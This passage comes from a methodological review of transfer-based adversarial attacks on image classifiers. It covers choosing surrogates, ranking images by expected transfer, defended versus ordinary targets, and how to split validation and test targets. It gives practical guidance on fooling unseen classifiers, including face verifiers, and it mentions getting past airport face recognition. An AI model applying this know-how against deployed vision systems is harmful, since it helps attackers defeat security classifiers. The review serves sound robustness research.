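Liu and colleagues then removed the blocks and the extra transformations, and the correlation rose to 0.78. When they scored images only by how well the images survived scaling, the correlation reached 0.97. Under the assumptions above, these correlations would give gains of about 9.8 and 12.1 points.

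An attacker with no access to other face models could not have seen these three numbers. Two warning signs were visible on the surrogate alone. It tolerated only mild geometric changes, and the scores for all the transformations rose and fell together. Liu and colleagues use these signs to justify the simpler attack, but the signs are easier to interpret once the failure is known. The idea of scoring by scaling alone came from the black-box results on ImageNet. Using those results is legitimate for an attack on faces, since it amounts to tuning on separate validation targets from another task, but it relies on information that was not available from the surrogate.

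They also offer a shortcut that skips the search. The attacker always scales the image and sets r to the strongest scaling that the surrogate's features tolerate. On faces this gave pᵣ = 1 and r = 1.4, close to the 0.9 and 1.5 that the simplified search found. With these values the attack cut the average area under the curve from 0.96 to 0.54, compared with 0.61 for the best competing attack. The area under the curve measures how well a verifier separates matching from non-matching pairs, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

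Liu and colleagues suggest why faces are harder. Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped and resized photographs, so they learn to recognise objects at many sizes, whereas face models train on faces cropped to a standard frame. In a controlled test with three versions of ResNet-50, transformation-based attacks transferred less well from surrogates trained with milder cropping or none. A surrogate can stand in for other models only to the extent that they tolerate the same changes to an image, which depends partly on how the models were trained and what training data they share.

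### One image at a time

None of this lets an attacker predict whether a particular image will fool the target. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that nobody can do so without knowing the target's weights. They are concerned with attackers who cannot risk failure, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low.

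In the first experiment, which was set up to favor the attacker, the surrogate and 100 targets shared an architecture, a training method and a set of training images of handwritten digits. They differed only in their random starting weights. The attacker made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets, and very few digits produced examples that fooled 80% or more.

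In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, they trained two surrogates that again differed only in their starting weights and ran identical attacks on both. The outcomes on 100 targets agreed 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted. Much of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and with those removed it fell to 27% and 14%. They also tried the digit examples on random forests, a type of classifier built from decision trees. An example's success rate on the neural networks correlated only weakly with its success rate on the forests, with a coefficient of 0.24.

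Katzir and Elovici tested a hard case, so certainty may be more attainable than their results suggest. The attack they used stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where its prediction changes, so a slight shift of the boundary in another network can undo the example. Most transfer attacks continue until they have used the whole perturbation budget. Removing the examples that never transferred also discards correct predictions of failure, which would help a cautious attacker decide which images not to send.

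Their data also show that some images are easier to attack than others on nearly any network. On the digits, success rates varied far more between source images (an overall standard deviation of 0.18) than between different perturbations of the same image (0.02).

### Ranking images by expected transfer

Levy, Amit, Elovici and colleagues (2022) later exploited that regularity in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They treat the target as a random draw from the models it might be, rather than predicting the outcome for one particular target. An example's expected transferability is the probability that it fools such a model. They estimate it by running the example through three extra surrogates that were not used to craft it, and averaging 1 minus each surrogate's confidence in the true class.

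On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, examples crafted on ResNet-18 fooled a Swin transformer 19.6% of the time. The success rate was 95.1% among the 5% of examples that the three models ranked highest, and 74.8% among the top 20%. Ranking by confidence is more useful here than ranking by the number of models fooled, since many examples fool all three and would tie.

Rankings based on the crafting surrogate alone mostly failed. Levy and colleagues tried one based on the surrogate's confidence on the clean image and another based on its sensitivity to random noise. The rankings helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of dataset, surrogate and target, and then only at the very top of the list. Neither score tests the finished adversarial image after a transformation, so these results are not direct evidence against self-transferability, but they do show that scores from a single model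 need checking.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that a surrogate's robustness did not reliably predict how well its adversarial examples transferred. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a white-box attack and used models from across the ranking as surrogates. Correlations between robustness and transfer were between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack.

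Levy and colleagues got their striking results by choosing among images, which suits an attacker with a large stock of malware or spam. An attacker who must alter one particular photograph can choose only among perturbations. To test this case, they made 27 versions of each image with random starting points, step sizes and numbers of iterations, and sent the one that ranked highest. This form of hyperparameter tuning for a single image usually helped, but only modestly, which fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that the choice of image matters much more than the choice of perturbation.

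An attacker willing to send some queries can learn about the target itself. The surrogate-selection method of Maho and colleagues sends the target 200 queries before crafting any adversarial images. On their scale, where zero means no better than a query-based attack, a random surrogate scored between −0.72 and −0.12 in three comparisons, the selected one between 0.12 and 0.40, and the best available one between 0.34 and 0.52.

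### Why averages are easier to predict

Suppose each image crafted with setting A has a 60% chance of fooling a target, and each image crafted with setting B has a 70% chance. If the outcomes are independent, then on a single image only B succeeds 28% of the time, only A succeeds 18% of the time, and both give the same result 54% of the time. Knowing that B is better would therefore hardly help to predict the result on one image. Over 1,000 images, however, B's expected lead is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so B will almost certainly fool the target more often.

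Comparing settings is also easier than predicting a success rate, because hard images and hard targets lower every setting's score alike. Liu and colleagues' correlations benefit both from comparing attacks and from averaging over many images and 14 models.

A real attacker usually faces one target, and if B works poorly on that network, sending more images will not help. Even with settings that did well on average, S4ST's success rate with ResNet-50 as the surrogate ranged from 63.0% on one transformer to 93.9% on two of the convolutional networks. An attacker can use a self-transferability score to choose a setting, but not to predict where in that range a new target will fall.

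Katzir and Elovici are right that transfer is a poor tool for an attacker who gets only one attempt. They also conclude that it is not much of a threat to real systems, but that does not follow for a spammer, who can send thousands of images and lose little even if most of them fail. For a spammer, raising the average success rate from 60% to 70% is worth two hours on a graphics card.

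## When the target differs from the models used for tuning

Using separate validation and test targets keeps the reported models out of the tuning, but both groups usually come from the same pool of public networks. Most targets so far were trained on the same images and classes as the surrogate, with a standard training recipe. A company's classifier may share none of these. If neither group contains a similar model, the attack may have nearly the same success rate on the validation and test targets but a much lower one on the company's classifier.

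### Unknown training data and unknown classes

In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) listed 18 published attacks and found that the surrogates and targets had overlapping class labels in all 18 and overlapping training data in nearly all. They count both kinds of overlap as knowledge that a strict transfer attacker lacks.

To remove that knowledge, they downloaded about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained their own surrogates on a hand-checked subset of them, roughly 1,000 per class. These surrogates distinguished 2, 14 or 25 classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000, and ten of the 25 classes are not in ImageNet.

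The attack was universal, meaning that the perturbation does not depend on the image. A generator network turns random noise into a perturbation, and is trained until its output fools the surrogates on many images. Jalwana and colleagues attacked images from six classes and measured how far accuracy fell on three ready-made ImageNet models, ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2. For comparison, they repeated the attack using ready-made ImageNet models as surrogates, which share the targets' data and class list. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

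| Surrogates | Own data, 2 classes | Own data, 14 classes | Own data, 25 classes | Shared data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The attacker without shared data does 4 to 14 points worse with 25 classes and 24 points worse with two. The missing knowledge doesn't explain all of this gap. The ready-made surrogates were trained on about 1.28 million images and the 25-class surrogates on about 25,000, so the ready-made ones may be better networks.

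The same team also ran the attack in the opposite direction, from ready-made ImageNet surrogates to 25-class targets trained on the downloaded images. The surrogates were still good but no longer matched the targets. Accuracy fell by 27.3, 59.3 and 58.3 points for the three sets of surrogates, 8 to 30 points less than with shared data. But networks with fewer classes were harder to fool in general, and the results did not change steadily with the number of classes. With the three-surrogate set, the targets lost 33.8 points with two classes, 43.9 with 14 and 27.3 with 25. Neither comparison precisely measures how much the missing knowledge weakens the attack.

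The ranking of the surrogate sets in the table varies less than their success rates. Wherever Jalwana and colleagues tested all three sets on the ImageNet models, the set with two ResNets came first and the three-surrogate set last, with or without shared data. A researcher who chose among these sets using validation targets with shared data would therefore have made the same choice but overestimated the success rate.

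Even the stricter attacker had some help, because its surrogates came from the same architecture families as the targets. ImageNet's photographs, like the attacker's, came from the web, so the two collections may overlap. Jalwana and colleagues also chose the type of noise fed to the generator by its effect on the ImageNet targets, where random noise beat one fixed noise image by 20.5 points to 14.3. This is target leakage, although it should also have helped the attack with shared data.

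An attacker can make up for some of the missing knowledge by querying the target. Retraining the two-class surrogates on 10,000 images per class, chosen to lie near the target's decision boundaries and labelled by the target, improved the attack by 5.1 points.

### A shared starting point

Many developers build a classifier by downloading a backbone, a network already trained on a very large set of images, and fine-tuning it for their own task. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbones, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. They attacked each classifier using others built on the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings.

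An attacker who had only the backbone's weights did about as well as one who knew everything about how the target was made except those weights. The simplest version of the attack changes the image so that its backbone features point in a different direction from the original's. It needs no fine-tuned surrogate, and it was often nearly as effective as an attack with full access to the target.

Two classifiers can therefore be closely related even if their classes and training data differ. If one is used for validation and the other for testing, the test target is not really held out. If both also share the surrogate's backbone, the reported success rate applies to an attacker who has guessed the target's backbone correctly.

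### Defended targets call for defended surrogates

Adversarial training changes a target more than new data does. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measured how nine attacks transferred to 78 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet targets. Some targets were ordinary, and others were defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images that the targets misclassified under VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also evens out the gradient over nearby images.

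| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ordinary targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, ordinary targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 15.7 | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 29.8 | 29.5 | 34.8 | 36.4 |

Surrogates, whether ordinary or defended, work best against targets of the same kind. Earlier benchmarks had used only ordinary surrogates. With these, the best of the nine attacks made defended CIFAR-10 targets misclassify 16.9% of images. Letting the attacker also choose a defended surrogate raised the expected accuracy loss by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.22 on ImageNet.

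Both figures compare the best attacks, chosen using the same targets on which the results are reported. Choosing attacks this way can inflate the results, but it cannot explain much of the difference, because even the third-best attack with a defended surrogate beat the best attack with an ordinary surrogate by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 4 on ImageNet. The average gain from switching to a defended surrogate was smaller across all nine attacks, at 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet.

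An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended can work out which surrogate to use. Let q be the probability that it is. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the defended surrogate is the better choice when

36.4q + 34.8(1 − q) > 30.0q + 58.2(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 0.78. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 0.80. It is this high because a defended surrogate gives up so much against an ordinary target (23 points on ImageNet) and gains so little against a defended one (6 points).

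Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger defences. At 4/255, LGV with an ordinary surrogate fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images but a defended ResNet-50 on fewer than 3%. Square Attack, which queries the target instead of using a surrogate, fooled the defended model on 16% of images with 1,000 queries. Replacing ordinary surrogates with defended ones raised the average success rate against defended targets by about 6.4 points but lowered it by 35.2 points against an ordinary target.

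Djilani and colleagues mostly left attack settings at their published defaults, which were developed largely on ordinary models. Better settings might have helped a little, though the choice of surrogate matters more. At 16/255, running the momentum attack for 50 steps instead of 10 raised its success on the defended ResNet-50 from 10.5% to 12.7%, and Liang and Pun's re-tuned attacks gained about a point on hardened targets.

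LGV's learning rate may matter for a different reason. LGV gained little from a defended surrogate because its extra training at a high learning rate removes the defence. When Djilani and colleagues tested ten networks collected this way from a robust model, a white-box attack fooled all of them every time. Ten ghost networks, made from the same model by random rescaling, still classified 51.5% of attacked images correctly. A researcher who tunes LGV's learning rate on undefended targets would have no reason to notice the loss of the defence, since it does no harm there.

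Defended models also vary too much to be treated as one group. A combination of one robust and one ordinary network ranked second among the RobustBench models against white-box attack. Yet the momentum attack from an ordinary surrogate fooled it on 2.0% of images at 4/255, more often than it fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the weakest of the nine models in the white-box test. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network makes the combination vulnerable. The rates are tiny, but their order is the reverse of what one would expect from the leaderboard.

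### The perturbation budget can reverse the choice

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates worked better even against ordinary targets. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget in the two studies above, which is probably the main reason their result differs. *Going Further* reports a similar pattern for slight adversarial training, which did worse than SAM at a budget of 2/255 but better at 8/255.

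*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) reports that, at 16/255, a plain iterative attack crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average. The same attack fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time when it was crafted on a defended Swin transformer.

The paper takes this as a warning about large budgets, which it argues can damage an image enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. It proposes four stricter tests:

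- an untargeted attack at 4/255, as the main test
- a targeted attack at 16/255
- transfer between a defended and an ordinary model of the same architecture
- images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack

The table shows the success rates of OPS, in per cent on 500 images, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. OPS was the best of seven attacks under the usual protocol.

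| Test | On the surrogate | Average on three other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 99.8 | 71.9 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 96.4 | 14.3 |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 100.0 | 11.7 |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 95.0 | 0.3 |

A smaller budget makes every attack harder, so the drop from 71.9% to 14.3% does not prove that most of the earlier success came from damage to the image. The plain attack from ResNet-50 is a useful control because it fooled only 6.2% with the same 16/255 budget, which shows that a perturbation of that size is not enough by itself. Random noise of equal size would have been a better control. The stricter tests are still worth running because they separate methods and settings that would all look strong at 16/255.

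In the same-architecture test, OPS transferred between an ordinary and a defended ResNet-50 only 2.2% of the time in each direction. This is the clearest reason to include defended models among the validation targets, since testing on many architectures without any defended models would not reveal the problem.

Success rates on defended targets are low partly because even a white-box attack often fails on them. The paper therefore also divides transfer success by white-box success on the same target. For example, the plain attack from a defended Swin fooled a defended ViT 13.6% of the time, about a third of the 42.0% it achieved with full access to the ViT. This division cannot change which setting scores highest on a single target. But it gives the hardest targets more weight in an average over several, so a researcher should decide whether to use it before tuning.

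### A target trained differently

A target can also differ in how its owner trained it, with no defence at all. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size used to train the target, and measured its resistance to one transfer attack and one query attack. (Momentum here belongs to the training of the network, not to the attack.)

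The transfer attack, Common Weakness, searches for a flat region of high loss shared by several surrogates. It used ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. Both attacks used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that a single network still classified correctly.

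| Dataset | Target's learning rate | Clean images | After transfer attack | After query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 65 | 14 | 30 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |

A lower learning rate makes a network more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. The effect was even larger when Zimmer and Karame trained three networks on separate thirds of CIFAR-10 and averaged their outputs. Depending on the learning rate, accuracy ranged from 2% to 66% after the transfer attack and from 20% to 48% after the query attack.

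The other settings mostly followed the same pattern. Less weight decay and larger batches helped against transfer attacks, while more weight decay and smaller batches tended to help against query attacks. Momentum was the exception, since Zimmer and Karame report that lowering it helps against both. The size of the effect depended on how the data were divided. When networks were trained on separate parts of the data, lowering momentum to 0.8 brought accuracy after the transfer attack to as much as 51%. The best accuracy for networks trained on the full dataset was 0% to 4%. For these networks, momentum and batch size made little difference to the query attack.

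On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 as a defence raises accuracy under the transfer attack by 9 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 22 points.

### Why the two attacks respond differently

Zimmer and Karame explain this by arguing that a lower learning rate leaves the network with a rougher loss, one whose gradient changes quickly as the image changes, and that the gradients of a rough target align poorly with those of a typical surrogate. When they compared targets with a surrogate trained at the default learning rate, the median cosine between the two gradients was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and close to zero for those trained at the lowest. By the formula ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ, when the cosine is close to zero, a step along the surrogate's gradient barely changes the target's loss.

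A query attack does not rely on the surrogate's gradient, and roughness helps it. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, g the target's gradient and σ the greatest curvature of its loss. An earlier result that they cite guarantees that any successful perturbation has a length of at least

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

As σ grows, the guaranteed distance shrinks, so an adversarial example may lie closer to the original image.

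The measurements support the argument about transfer better than the theory does. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper bound on the probability of transfer and state that it falls as the target gets rougher. But the target's curvature appears with a minus sign in a denominator, so a rougher target on its own raises the bound. Their conclusion holds only if the surrogate's and target's gradients also become misaligned enough to outweigh this effect.

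### A defence can overfit to its test attacks

They also used a genetic algorithm to search for training settings that resist both attacks, trying 100 combinations for each arrangement of networks and data. For a single CIFAR-10 network, the selected settings gave 51% accuracy after the transfer attack, compared with an average of 8% over the settings tried earlier, and 30% after the query attack, compared with an average of 28%.

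The search scored every combination against Common Weakness and Square Attack, and the reported figures are the best scores from that search. The defense was therefore tuned on the same attacks used to report its results, much as an attack can be tuned on the targets it is reported against. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the best of 100 equally good settings would appear almost 4 points better than it is. This is small compared with the 43-point gain against transfer attacks. The gains against query-based attacks were only 2 to 10 points across the four arrangements, and the smaller ones could be due to chance.

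The ten surrogates are a bigger worry because they were all trained with the default recipe, while the search found targets that differ from it. An attacker who had read the paper would train surrogates at a low learning rate too, and Zimmer and Karame do not report that test. This might not help the attacker much, since two rough networks need not be rough in the same way, but the 51% depends on whether it does. A fair final test would use new surrogates trained with the selected settings, a query attack that played no part in the search, and fresh images.

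Adversarial training did better on the single network, by 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 points against query-based attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy. But it is much slower, taking up to 40 GPU hours to train each model.

A transfer attacker who tunes on validation targets trained with one recipe can miss failures on targets trained with another. The Common Weakness attack fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained at the default learning rate on nearly every attempt, but failed on about half the images when only that learning rate was changed. Gubri and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 targets with one recipe, so their split could not have exposed this kind of failure.

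### Building the two groups of targets

Both groups should vary in whatever the attacker cannot find out about the target. Architecture is easy to vary because public libraries offer dozens. Training data and training recipe take more work, since most public ImageNet models share the same data and often much of the same recipe. A researcher can train a few extra targets on separately collected images and at unusual learning rates, which takes little compute on CIFAR-10 and is possible on ImageNet with a limited set of classes.

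The models should then be split by family, with all models fine-tuned from one backbone in the same group. At least some test targets should come from families absent from the validation group, which is where *Going Further* was weakest. The surrogate's backbone should appear in neither group unless the attacker knows it under the threat model.

Ordinary and defended targets need separate results, and probably separate tuning, because the best surrogate for one is a poor choice for the other. An average over both depends on how many of each the researcher collected. In the ImageNet half of the November 2025 comparison, 68 of the 85 targets were ordinary, and the ordinary surrogate has the better average for VNI-FGSM, 53% to 35%. On CIFAR-10, 66 of the 78 targets were defended, and the defended surrogate has the better average, 30% to 26%. The attacker's best choice is the same on both datasets,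 and the averages favour different surrogates only because RobustBench had more CIFAR-10 models.

Each perturbation budget also needs its own tuning and results, since the surrogate that works better at 4/255 may work worse at 16/255. Shared training data is less of a problem for tuning, judging by the stable rankings in Jalwana and colleagues' table, but success on targets with shared data should be reported in a separate column.

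If targets can differ in five ways, with two options for each, there are 32 kinds of target, far more than most studies can test. Starting from one standard kind and changing one feature at a time requires only six, but misses combinations such as a defended model with unfamiliar data. With three targets of each kind and a standard deviation of 6 points between targets, the average for each kind has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to detect the 23-point loss from a mismatched surrogate, but not to choose between two momentum values whose results differ by a point. Publishing the result for every target requires no extra experiments, and it lets readers interested in a particular classifier look at the results for the models most like it.
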